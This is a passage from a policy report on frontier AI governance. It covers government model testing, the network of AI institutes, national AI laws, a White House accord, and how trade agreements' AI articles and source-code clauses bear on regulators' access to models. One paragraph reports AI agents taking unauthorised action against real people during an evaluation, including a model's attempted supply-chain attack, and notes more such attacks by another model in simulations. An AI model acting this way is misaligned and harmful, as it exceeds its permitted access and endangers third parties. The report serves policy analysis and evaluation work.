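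The models achieved these results under favourable conditions. They ran without the cyber safeguards that apply to public users, faced no resistance from human defenders, and had extra access at the start because of a setup error. Still, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows a large jump in ability, and only a tester with access to the model without its safeguards could have measured it. That is deeper access than Clifford described to MPs in 2023, when he expected officials to test the version the public would get. It does not require a copy of the weights, though, so an opponent of the example law could cite Zero Energy as proof that a government can run a demanding test without one.

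AISI finished its tests on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within days and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating that AISI's results supported. AISI published its findings on 1 December. AISI could inform OpenAI's decision and warn companies to improve their defences, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

Government testing has also created a danger. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, changed the security of its test environment and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). It then used fully simulated scenarios to look for the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*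 (2026) reports that the model made more such attacks than earlier OpenAI models did. A country that adopted the example law would need a laboratory able to contain the models it tested, which few countries have.

### The network of institutes

In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley testing statement took up its plan for shared methods and standards. They agreed to a leaders' declaration, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records their agreement to cooperate on safety science and refers back to the Bletchley testing session.

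The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Chile and Malaysia are not members.

Britain had already dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name when the United States did the same in June 2025, renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members of the international network of institutes resisted a similar change that summer, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. The network still dropped the word in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts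 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES (2026), which addresses independent organisations that evaluate models. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should define what they want to learn before choosing a test, use comparable settings and scoring, and keep adequate logs. They should work hard to draw out a model's full abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Member institutes have also begun to discuss what to publish. The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

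None of this requires members to test anything. It also doesn't specify which test result should stop a release, which is what a regulator would most need from a standard. The American centre, CAISI, also treats the network as a place to pursue national interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" there alongside rigorous measurement.

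### Two bodies for shared science

The report commissioned from Yoshua Bengio at Bletchley arrived on schedule. An interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025. A second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the second edition as specific about tests and safeguards and candid about weak benchmarks and missing evidence. The edition also covers "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance to add certain protections if a model shows a certain ability.

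The reports are not binding, so their value in a trade dispute would come from wide acceptance, which has narrowed. The United States backed the first full edition but declined to back the second. A government defending the example law against an American complaint could still cite the reports' evidence, but it could no longer say that the United States had endorsed the latest edition.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly also created a scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The panel covers only non-military AI, but its subject is wider than that of Bengio's group because it includes the opportunities and effects of AI as well as its risks. Its annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel also gives many more countries a part in choosing the scientists.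 The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against.

### National laws on frontier AI

Several participants at Bletchley thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing, and some legislatures have since passed laws that provide one. The table compares the main duties that three of these laws place on frontier developers. Computing power here means the total number of calculations used to train a model.

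| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | Presumption of "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ calculations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Above 10²⁶ calculations, with the fullest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
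| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The two American laws mainly turn the Seoul promises into legal duties. A large developer that releases a frontier model in California without a safety report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, now risks a penalty. But the developer still writes its own framework, and neither state tests the model.

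The EU comes closer to the example law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, demand access to do so, including to source code, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But a company doesn't have to wait for an official test before selling a model, and the Commission can choose whether to test it, whereas the example law would require a test of every frontier model.

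South Korea, the host of the second summit, has had a general AI law in force since January 2026. It includes risk management duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. China already had advance controls when it attended Bletchley. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. These requirements apply at a similar stage to those in the example law, but much of the content of the Chinese rules concerns political and other prohibited material.

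Britain hosted the Bletchley summit but has moved slowly since. In July 2024 a new government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. More than a year later, AISI's access to models still depended on agreements with companies.

The White House has proposed a national framework that would override the state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The proposal was not law when AGORA collected its copy in July 2026. If Congress adopted it, American frontier developers' legal duties at home could shrink to those in the federal law.

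### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord lists four steps for each company. These include setting up internal controls, having an independent auditor check that they work, and forming a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

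Amazon and Microsoft had both endorsed the Bletchley testing statement. They attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). The article also says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly drafted the accord, so a company bound by the promises also helped to choose them.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January (The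 Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), wording that a trade lawyer would recognise as a best-endeavours clause.

One of the controls should ensure that models do not get into other computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is a sensible response to the year's incidents. An outside auditor could catch a company that ignores its own rules. But the company hires the auditor and writes the standards, so the arrangement only partly stops developers from assessing themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he doubted it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety.

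The accord gives foreign governments nothing to enforce. Chile could not challenge an American company for failing to hire an auditor, and the US government took on no duty to share audit results.

### The other deferred policies

Officials still have little say while a company is training a model. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send summaries to the state. Both rules warn officials earlier than a condition of sale would, but neither requires officials to test a model before its training is finished.

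The EU has gone further than the example law on open models. Its AI Act can apply to models that companies give away, and the duties on systemic risk still apply to the most powerful ones. Researchers have also looked for protections that stay with a model after people download it. In October 2026, AISI reported on a method that removes dangerous material from the training data of open biological models. The method worked, but further training by a user might undo it.

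California came close to requiring an "infallible off-switch" in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure in high-risk systems, which include some uses in critical infrastructure, but this is a much more modest requirement because the button only interrupts one system. The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, which partly addresses concerns about elections. Sharing the benefits of AI, the vaguest item on the Bletchley list, has had the most political success and became the main theme of the summits.

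### The summits and the argument over global governance

The summits have become less frequent. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi twelve months after Paris. The next, in Geneva in June 2027, will come about sixteen months after New Delhi. The meetings have also changed in kind, from about 150 participants at Bletchley to a summit that India opened to 300,000 people and that Brookings considered more of a trade show than a policy conference.

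In Paris, about 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The two refused for different reasons. The British government found the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. In his speech, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

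A year later both countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China. It initially had 88 backers (86 countries and two international organisations), and Brookings put the number at 91 in March. The Declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks and focuses on spreading the use of AI. It keeps safety on the agenda by treating security and trustworthiness as foundations for wider use, but it does not call for anyone to test a model. It probably gained such broad support in large part because it demands so little of its backers.

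The US government objects to only some kinds of cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his country would "totally reject global governance of AI", but he also called regulatory frameworks a necessity. He said countries should secure their own "strategic autonomy", preferably by buying American chips, cloud services and models. Brookings takes the American signature to mean that Washington may accept voluntary arrangements while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

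China argues for more global governance centred on the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced two weeks before Bletchley, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups based on ideology. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, to help developing countries get access to AI. These proposals stress national sovereignty, so China's support for a UN role does not mean that it would let foreign inspectors test its models.

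The UN's forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Governments can use it to compare policies and hear from the new scientific panel, but it has no mandate to make rules. The United States and China have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump played down the idea of going further, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

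## What trade agreements already say about AI

A few trade agreements already have articles on AI and, unlike the summit texts, these agreements are treaties. The articles mostly commit governments to exchange views and encourage responsible use of AI. A government bound by one of them would probably comply with its AI article whether it adopted the example law or ignored frontier AI altogether.

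### How common AI provisions are

The WTO found that about 2 per cent of trade agreements have an explicit provision on AI, which would be seven or eight of the 375 now in force. ESCAP, the United Nations' regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, counted 18. The totals depend heavily on whether they include passing references to AI and on when the count ended. Even 18 is a small share of the agreements that Burri counted as having digital trade chapters.

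A closer look at the wording comes from Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei (2024), in *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*. They took 12 agreements concluded between March 2018 and January 2023, sorted the digital provisions into 34 issues, and scored each agreement on every issue from 0 to 4:

- 0: the agreement has no provision on the issue
- 1: the wording only expresses a hope or intention, as in "recognize the importance of" or "shall endeavour to"
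- 2: the commitment is binding but vague, for instance to "cooperate" or "exchange information"
- 3: the commitment is binding and specific, so a government could reasonably be found in breach
- 4: the commitment is binding, specific, wide in scope and very detailed

Six of the 12 agreements have a provision on AI, of which three score 1 and three score 2. The proportion is weak evidence about trade agreements in general, because Jones and colleagues chose agreements for their extensive digital content. The scores are more informative, because they show that no government in the sample had made a promise about AI specific enough for a panel to enforce with confidence.

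The newer count by Khorana and Mahate, of 16 agreements involving 50 countries, instead covers rules on the data and computing that AI companies need. An agreement can have all of these rules without mentioning AI. Khorana and Mahate found that agreements are converging faster in the subjects they cover than in the depth of their legal commitments, and that a small group of countries writes the templates that most others adopt.

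### Singapore and the first AI articles

The agreement that China and Mauritius signed in 2019 mentions AI only in passing. Two agreements signed in 2020 each have a full article on it. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June, and Singapore and Australia signed their own digital economy agreement in August. The Singapore-Australia agreement took effect first, that December, making it the first treaty in force with a standalone article on AI.

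Both articles promote ethical frameworks for governing AI and principles for using it responsibly. The later article in the Australia–UK agreement of December 2021 focuses on the economic benefits of AI, though it also recognises the relevance of governance frameworks. The UK–Singapore agreement of February 2022 covers policy frameworks and algorithmic transparency, meaning openness about how automated systems reach their decisions. The UK–New Zealand agreement, signed the same month, adds industry-led standards and unintended bias. The UK has since extended this series of treaties to India, one of the world's largest economies, through an agreement in force since July 2026.

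Scoring these articles takes some judgement. Jones and colleagues describe the UK–Singapore article as including substantive obligations on policy frameworks and transparency, yet they give it a 1, the score for non-binding wording. They give the New Zealand–UK article a 2.

Singapore's influence extends well beyond AI. Between 2020 and 2023, trade agreements introduced 14 issues that earlier US-led agreements had not covered, including digital identities and electronic invoices, and Singapore was a party every time. As a small country that depends on trade, it wants to be a hub for data as it already is for shipping and finance. Its main trading partners are China and the United States, so it has much to lose if the large powers regulate technology in incompatible ways.

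Singapore also had its own AI policies. It launched a model AI governance framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2019 and a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022, so its negotiators could point to a working example when they asked other governments to promote such frameworks.

US negotiators instead prioritized market access for American technology companies, and none of the three US-led agreements in the study has an AI provision. Chile has an AI article in DEPA, but the United States is not a party to that agreement. If the American model sold to Chilean hospitals in the earlier example harmed patients, the article would give Chile no claim against the US government.

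### A cooperation clause, verb by verb

The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore mentions AI without requiring much. It took effect on 1 February 2026 (Geist, *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, 2026). It has no separate AI article, but Article 14, on cooperation, names AI and uses several kinds of verb.

In the article's opening sentence, the EU and Singapore "affirm" that their Digital Partnership, a cooperation initiative they signed in 2023, is "the key framework for digital cooperation", including on AI. This records a shared opinion, and it is hard to see how a government could breach it except by announcing that it no longer held that opinion. The sentence also leaves the substantive work on AI to the partnership rather than the trade agreement.

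The next commitment is binding, because the two sides "shall exchange information on regulatory matters in the context of digital trade". The subjects listed are electronic signatures, spam, the protection of consumers and platform workers, copyright, and "any other matters relevant for the development of digital trade".

That list does not name AI. If Singapore refused to tell the EU anything about how it regulates frontier models, the EU would first have to persuade a panel that AI regulation is relevant to the development of digital trade, which it probably could. It would then have to show that Singapore had failed to exchange information, although the article sets no deadline, format or minimum amount. Singapore could respond by sending its published guidelines.

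The EU would be even less likely to obtain the results of a model evaluation. Article 37 lets each side withhold confidential information if disclosure would harm the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests. Results that describe how a model helps with cyberattacks could qualify on both grounds.

The EU and Singapore "shall, where appropriate, cooperate and participate actively in international fora" to promote digital trade. A government that skipped a meeting could argue that attendance was not appropriate. To breach this commitment over AI, it would have to refuse almost all contact on the subject.

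Elsewhere in the agreement, the parties "shall not impose customs duties on electronic transmissions". A government that charges a duty on a download breaches that promise, and a panel could establish the breach from a single invoice.

The standalone AI articles leave governments similar freedom. Under the New Zealand–UK article, cooperation may cover ethical use, industry-led standards and algorithmic transparency. These topics are optional, so a government could neglect any of them and still comply by cooperating on something else.

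### Whether a panel could hear a complaint

Governments have seldom excluded their AI articles from dispute settlement. Of the six agreements with AI provisions that Jones and colleagues scored, only Australia–UK excludes its AI article, because the article is in an innovation chapter that dispute panels cannot consider. The article has a score of 2, which means it legally binds both governments, but neither has a formal way to enforce it.

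The EU's agreements with Singapore and South Korea each apply the dispute procedure of the existing free trade agreement with that country, and neither makes an exception for AI. A panel could therefore hear a complaint about most of these provisions. Their wording protects governments, because it leaves little that a complainant could prove they had breached.

### The EU's agreements with Singapore, South Korea and Canada

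The EU's digital trade agreements have no AI articles, but their footnotes are more useful than such articles to a government that wants to regulate AI. The agreement with Singapore forbids several kinds of restriction on data flows, with an exception for legitimate public policy objectives much like the CPTPP's. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as one possible objective.

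Another article bars the European Union and Singapore from requiring prior authorisation "solely on the ground that a service is provided online". A footnote confirms that governments may still require authorisation on other policy grounds. The example law would qualify, since its reason for testing is the danger of the model.

The agreement with South Korea, published as the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2025), comes closer to describing the example law. It bans governments from requiring their approval before data is transferred to the other party's territory. Under a footnote, this ban does not prevent a government from requiring "the certification or conformity assessment" of digital products and services, including AI, "before their commercialisation or use in its territory". Conformity assessment means testing, inspection or certification that shows a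 product meets a rule or standard.

This clarification is valuable but narrow. It limits the effect of a single ban on data approvals and leaves the rest of the agreement in place, including the clause on source code. A government that relies on it must be enforcing laws consistent with the agreement or acting for cybersecurity. The footnote also permits governments to act but doesn't require them to, so South Korea and the EU could each decide never to test a frontier model.

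Even so, this footnote would help a government defend the example law more than a whole article on ethical frameworks would, because the footnote covers mandatory checks before sale, which a trading partner is likely to challenge. The EU and South Korea had good reason to protect their own AI laws.

The EU and South Korea signed their Digital Trade Agreement in June 2026. The European Parliament still has to consent before the EU can ratify it, according to the EEAS's *EU and the Republic of Korea sign landmark Digital Trade Agreement*.

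The agreement with Canada is at an earlier stage. Negotiators finished it on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after they began. According to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026), lawyers must now check the text and translators must put it into all the EU's languages before it goes to the Council and the Parliament. In early November Geist thought the text was unlikely to appear for months.

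Its AI content is therefore uncertain. Geist expects the agreement to resemble the ones with Singapore and South Korea, in which case AI would probably appear in similar footnotes. But in August the two sides had not yet settled the agreement's scope or its treatment of source code, according to Kroet (2026), in *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit*. The official summary on Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) lists seven examples of areas in which Canada keeps its ability to regulate. They include cybersecurity and national security but not AI.

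### The ASEAN framework

Malaysia, which hosts the data centre in the running example, will soon have a digital treaty with its neighbours that covers AI. On 14 November 2026 the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila. It sets common rules on subjects including data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, as Cepeda reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). It is due to take effect 180 days after the signing, according to Ranosa-Joshi in *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (2026). That would be mid-May 2027, a little later than Cepeda's "early 2027".

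Officials have described the AI content only in general terms. When the negotiations ended, ASEAN (2026) listed "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence" among the areas covered, alongside online safety and the mobility of digital workers. Abu Hassan's *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (2026) reports that Singapore's trade ministry went further, claiming that the framework broke new ground on AI, financial technology and source code protection. Neither description mentions a duty to test AI models.

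A demanding duty of that kind would be surprising, because many of the countries could not meet a common obligation to evaluate frontier models. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said the pact had taken several years to negotiate and reflected how much its members differ in readiness, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). Cepeda also reports that countries will implement it at different speeds.

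### What the AI provisions leave out

The main elements of frontier AI safety are missing both from the six AI provisions in the study by Jones and colleagues and from the EU's agreements with Singapore and South Korea. These agreements have:

- no duty to evaluate a model, before or after its release
- no threshold of capability or computing power at which stricter rules begin
- no duty to notify other governments of a serious AI incident
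- no rule specific to frontier models

This is easy to explain for the six older agreements, which date from before the Bletchley summit, when few trade negotiators had reason to think about frontier models. The EU has less of an excuse. It backed the Bletchley testing statement, as did Singapore and South Korea, but the digital trade agreements it then concluded with each of them include nothing from that statement.

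Negotiators had drafting models that could have helped fill these gaps. The EU and Singapore must inform each other about measures they adopt on personal data, including rules for transferring data abroad, and negotiators could have written a similar duty for AI incidents. Under the nearest provision, which is on cybersecurity, the two sides "shall endeavour" to deal with incidents promptly and share information. That might cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's network, but only as a cyber incident, and the governments would only have to try to respond and share information.

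Provisions on testing are just as weak. Three of the agreements that Jones and colleagues scored encourage cooperation on standards and conformity assessment for digital technology, and all three score 1. The EU and Singapore agreed to try to use arrangements for recognising each other's conformity assessment results. If they one day treated model evaluations as conformity assessment, this could save a developer from repeating a test, but it would not oblige either government to run one.

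### The case for soft clauses

Negotiators chose weak wording for AI clauses on purpose. Two Singaporean trade negotiators told Jones and colleagues that it suits a field where technology moves quickly and governments are still unsure how to regulate it well, even at home. On this view, an early binding rule could lock in a mistake. A soft clause starts discussions between officials, which bring their approaches closer together and make firmer commitments possible later.

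New Zealand's experience somewhat supports the worry about making binding commitments too early. It agreed to the CPTPP's source code clause, but in 2021 a tribunal found that the clause breached the Treaty of Waitangi, the country's founding agreement with the Māori. New Zealand has since left such clauses out of its trade agreements.

The scores can help show whether soft clauses become firmer over time. The table follows AI and two older subjects through eight of the agreements. Paperless trade means replacing paper customs documents with electronic ones.

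| Agreement | Signed | Paperless trade | Cybersecurity cooperation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | March 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| USMCA | November 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DEPA | June 2020 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia–Singapore | August 2020 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia–UK | December 2021 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| UK–Singapore | February 2022 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| New Zealand–UK | February 2022 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea–Singapore | January 2023 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

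Paperless trade is the best evidence that weak commitments become stronger over time. In the CPTPP, governments only stated an intention to accept electronic documents. Five years later, South Korea and Singapore promised to connect their national systems for submitting them. Cybersecurity is evidence against this, because its cooperation clauses score 1 throughout the table. AI shows no clear trend either, and the newest AI article in the table scores no higher than the one in DEPA.

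Commitments on paperless trade probably advanced because the systems already worked. Singapore was a very early adopter of the "single window", a portal for submitting all customs documents, and had run projects to link such systems with other countries before making a detailed promise to South Korea. Clauses on electronic payments were similarly firmer where central banks had already built links. If AI follows the same path, governments would agree on reliable tests before accepting binding duties to evaluate models, and soft clauses alone would not produce those tests.

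Supporters can also point to the spread of the wording. Australia and New Zealand each included an AI article in an agreement with the UK that did not involve Singapore. By the end of 2023, China, Canada, Costa Rica and Peru had all applied to join DEPA. At the WTO, where Singapore co-chairs talks on electronic commerce, China proposed language on electronic payments that resembled DEPA's. The British official who negotiated with Singapore said much of the agreement's strategic value came from the example it could set.

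But copied wording is weak evidence of changed behaviour. Jones and colleagues examined treaty texts and diplomacy, not whether an AI article had led any government to test a model or change a law. Britain and Singapore now cooperate on evaluating advanced AI through the arrangements that began at Bletchley. That work has its own institutions and political backing, so it is hard to credit it to their 2022 trade agreement, though the agreement may have made officials more familiar with each other.

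Soft clauses can still lead to useful meetings. The EU and South Korea will have a working group on digital trade that normally meets once a year, and either side can call an extra meeting. Either government could use these meetings to propose comparing methods for testing frontier models. The other would have to attend but would not have to agree to anything.

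## Source code clauses and regulators' access to AI models

Many trade agreements with AI articles also contain a source code clause, which forbids governments from requiring access to a company's code before it may sell its product. The example law requires that access. The clause binds governments much more firmly than the AI articles, which are too soft to stop a government from adopting the law. The seriousness of the conflict varies by treaty, because negotiators have rewritten the exceptions several times. It also depends on whether model weights count as source code, which the main treaties leave unclear.

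### Why companies and governments wanted the clauses

Source code, the instructions a programmer writes for a computer, reveals how a program works, so a rival with a copy can skip much of the development. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a brief for British policymakers, that some governments took advantage of this by making foreign companies disclose proprietary technology as a condition of doing business. Critics call this forced technology transfer. Companies that agreed had to trust a foreign ministry not to pass their code to a local competitor.

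Governments with software companies to protect responded by promising in trade agreements not to demand source code as a condition of market access. *Electronic Commerce*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that under the Trans-Pacific clause, Australian suppliers will not have to hand over valuable source code to sell in the other member countries. USTR's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet* likewise presents the USMCA clause as protection against forced disclosure.

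The negotiators were worried about governments that wanted to copy software. But the bans on demanding source code apply whatever the government's reason, so they also cover inspectors who want to test the software.

### The bans and their exceptions

The CPTPP's Article 14.17 is the oldest of the clauses compared here. The USMCA has a version in Article 19.16, and the EU–UK trade agreement has one in Article 207. A more recent British version is Article 132-P of the *UK-Ukraine Digital Trade Agreement* (UK government, 2023), which took effect on 1 September 2024. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) reproduces the clauses that the United States obtained in its 2025 tariff deals with Malaysia and Cambodia.

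| Agreement | What a government may not demand | What its regulators may still demand |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Changes to the code so that the software complies with the law |
| USMCA | Source code or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Access for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action |
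| EU–UK | Source code, whether or not a sale depends on it | Access under laws on public safety "with regard to users online" |
| UK–Ukraine | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, whether or not a sale depends on them | Access "in furtherance of" an investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action |
| US–Malaysia and US–Cambodia | Technology, production processes, source code or other proprietary knowledge, as a condition of doing business | Access to source code or its algorithms for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action |

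Most of these agreements include a separate exception for courts. Malaysia negotiated more exceptions than Cambodia did, including ones for commercial contracts, government procurement and software that runs critical infrastructure. Some of these match exceptions in the CPTPP, to which Malaysia already belonged.

### Whose software the bans protect

Each clause protects only software owned by a person or company from another party to the treaty. The CPTPP clause does not apply to the example of an American model sold to Chilean hospitals, because the United States is not a member. A Japanese developer could ask its government to object to the example law, but an American one could not unless a subsidiary in a member country owned the software. Canada would be much more exposed to objections if it adopted the law, because the USMCA protects American software.

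The example law sets the kind of condition of sale that the CPTPP and the USMCA prohibit. But if a company sells access over the internet, the software may never enter the country, and a government could argue that nobody there imports or buys the software, only its answers. Both clauses also cover conditions on "use", though, and a panel could well decide that a doctor who sends questions to a distant model is using it. This argument does not arise under the EU–UK and UK–Ukraine clauses, which ban demands for source code in general and therefore need wider exceptions.

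The CPTPP clause is also limited to mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to is mass-market software on any ordinary reading, but a model that a developer adapts for a single hospital network may not be, and a government could also argue that hospitals are critical infrastructure. The example law makes no such distinctions, so it would still breach the clause for ordinary commercial models from other member countries.

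Governments have more freedom as customers. The digital trade chapters of the CPTPP and the USMCA exclude government procurement, so a health ministry could demand access to code from any developer that wanted to supply public hospitals. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, treats this exclusion as a flaw in the chapter. The exclusion is useful to a safety regulator, but it doesn't cover purchases by private hospitals. Jones and colleagues also point out that the procurement contract may not reach far enough down the supply chain. The company that sells a diagnostic tool to the hospital may have built it on another company's model.

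### Whether source code includes algorithms and weights

None of the six agreements in the table defines source code. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a panel would give the term its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. That meaning may be hard to establish, because computer scientists told Jones and colleagues that their field has no settled definition.

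Some of the treaties are clearer on algorithms. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". The UK–Ukraine agreement covers an algorithm embedded in source code but not the same algorithm in another form, "including in prose". A British regulator could therefore make a Ukrainian company explain in writing how its software ranks job applicants, even if the ban protected the code itself.

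Weights are harder to classify. Programmers write source code, whereas weights are numbers produced by training and kept in a separate file, and nobody can read them as a series of steps. The USMCA covers an algorithm only if it is "expressed in that source code". The weights are not expressed there, so there is a good textual argument that a regulator may demand them.

The opposing argument, that the clauses do cover model weights, relies on usage and purpose. People often call a machine learning model "code" because a computer can execute it, and Jones and colleagues think a panel could reasonably extend the term to algorithms, training data and datasets. The clauses also exist to protect valuable secrets, and the weights are probably a frontier developer's most valuable secret. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, which the code alone would not allow. The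 textual argument looks stronger, but a government that relied on it would be taking a real risk.

The USMCA countries could remove the doubt with an AI-specific interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, kept by the ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists this as a possible outcome of the agreement's current review. The ICPA had found no published American or Mexican proposal covering the whole digital chapter.

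The wording of the deals with Malaysia and Cambodia favours developers. The two governments may not demand "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge", and weights are plainly proprietary knowledge. But the exception for investigations covers only source code and algorithms expressed in it. If weights are not source code, Malaysia could demand the code of a dangerous model during an investigation but could not make access to the weights a condition of doing business. This gap may be accidental, since the negotiators widened the ban but kept an exception almost identical to the USMCA's. In the running example, the gap would affect the country whose data centre holds the weights.

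Jones and colleagues also argue that even a fairly narrow definition of source code could include application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which other software sends requests to a model. They worry that this would obstruct the simplest tests. The concern seems overstated for most evaluations, because a tester who sends questions through an API receives answers, not code. Still, excluding APIs explicitly in the treaty, as they recommend, would have little downside.

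### Whether regulators may test every model before release

The CPTPP has no specific exception that lets a safety regulator see source code. A government may order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but the treaty's source code clause gives the government no right to read the code to check that it complies. A CPTPP country that adopted the example law would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions.

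Under the USMCA, the dispute would depend on the meaning of "specific". If Canada adopted the example law and the United States complained, Canada could answer that each examination is specific because its officials examine one named model at a time. The United States could reply that the law requires code from every developer as a condition of sale. The American argument is better, because the ban would have almost no effect if a universal requirement counted as a series of specific examinations. It also fits the criticism, which Jones and colleagues record, that US agreements allow case-by-case access but no general checks before release.

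Canada could reduce the risk by separating model testing from code inspection in the law. Every developer would have to submit its model for testing through an API, but the regulator could demand the source code only if the test results gave it a specific reason to.

The certification provision in Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement is the part of the article closest to the example law. It confirms only that the agreement's general and security exceptions apply to measures taken "in the context of a certification procedure", so the government would still have to satisfy the conditions of one of those exceptions.

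A more promising part of Article 207 protects a regulator's demand for code under laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online", provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The demand need not be part of a specific investigation, so the provision could support routine testing. Its wording would fit a model that gives its users dangerous medical advice, but it may not cover one that helps a criminal attack a power station, because the attack would mainly endanger people who have never used the model.

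The UK–Ukraine agreement would be the most likely to permit the example law. Its exception omits the word "specific" and extends to a "designated conformity assessment body", whose normal work includes checking products before they go on sale. Jones and colleagues read the wording as allowing checks before release as well as investigations afterwards. The government must protect the code and limit access to people essential to the work.

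### Whether a private auditor may see the code

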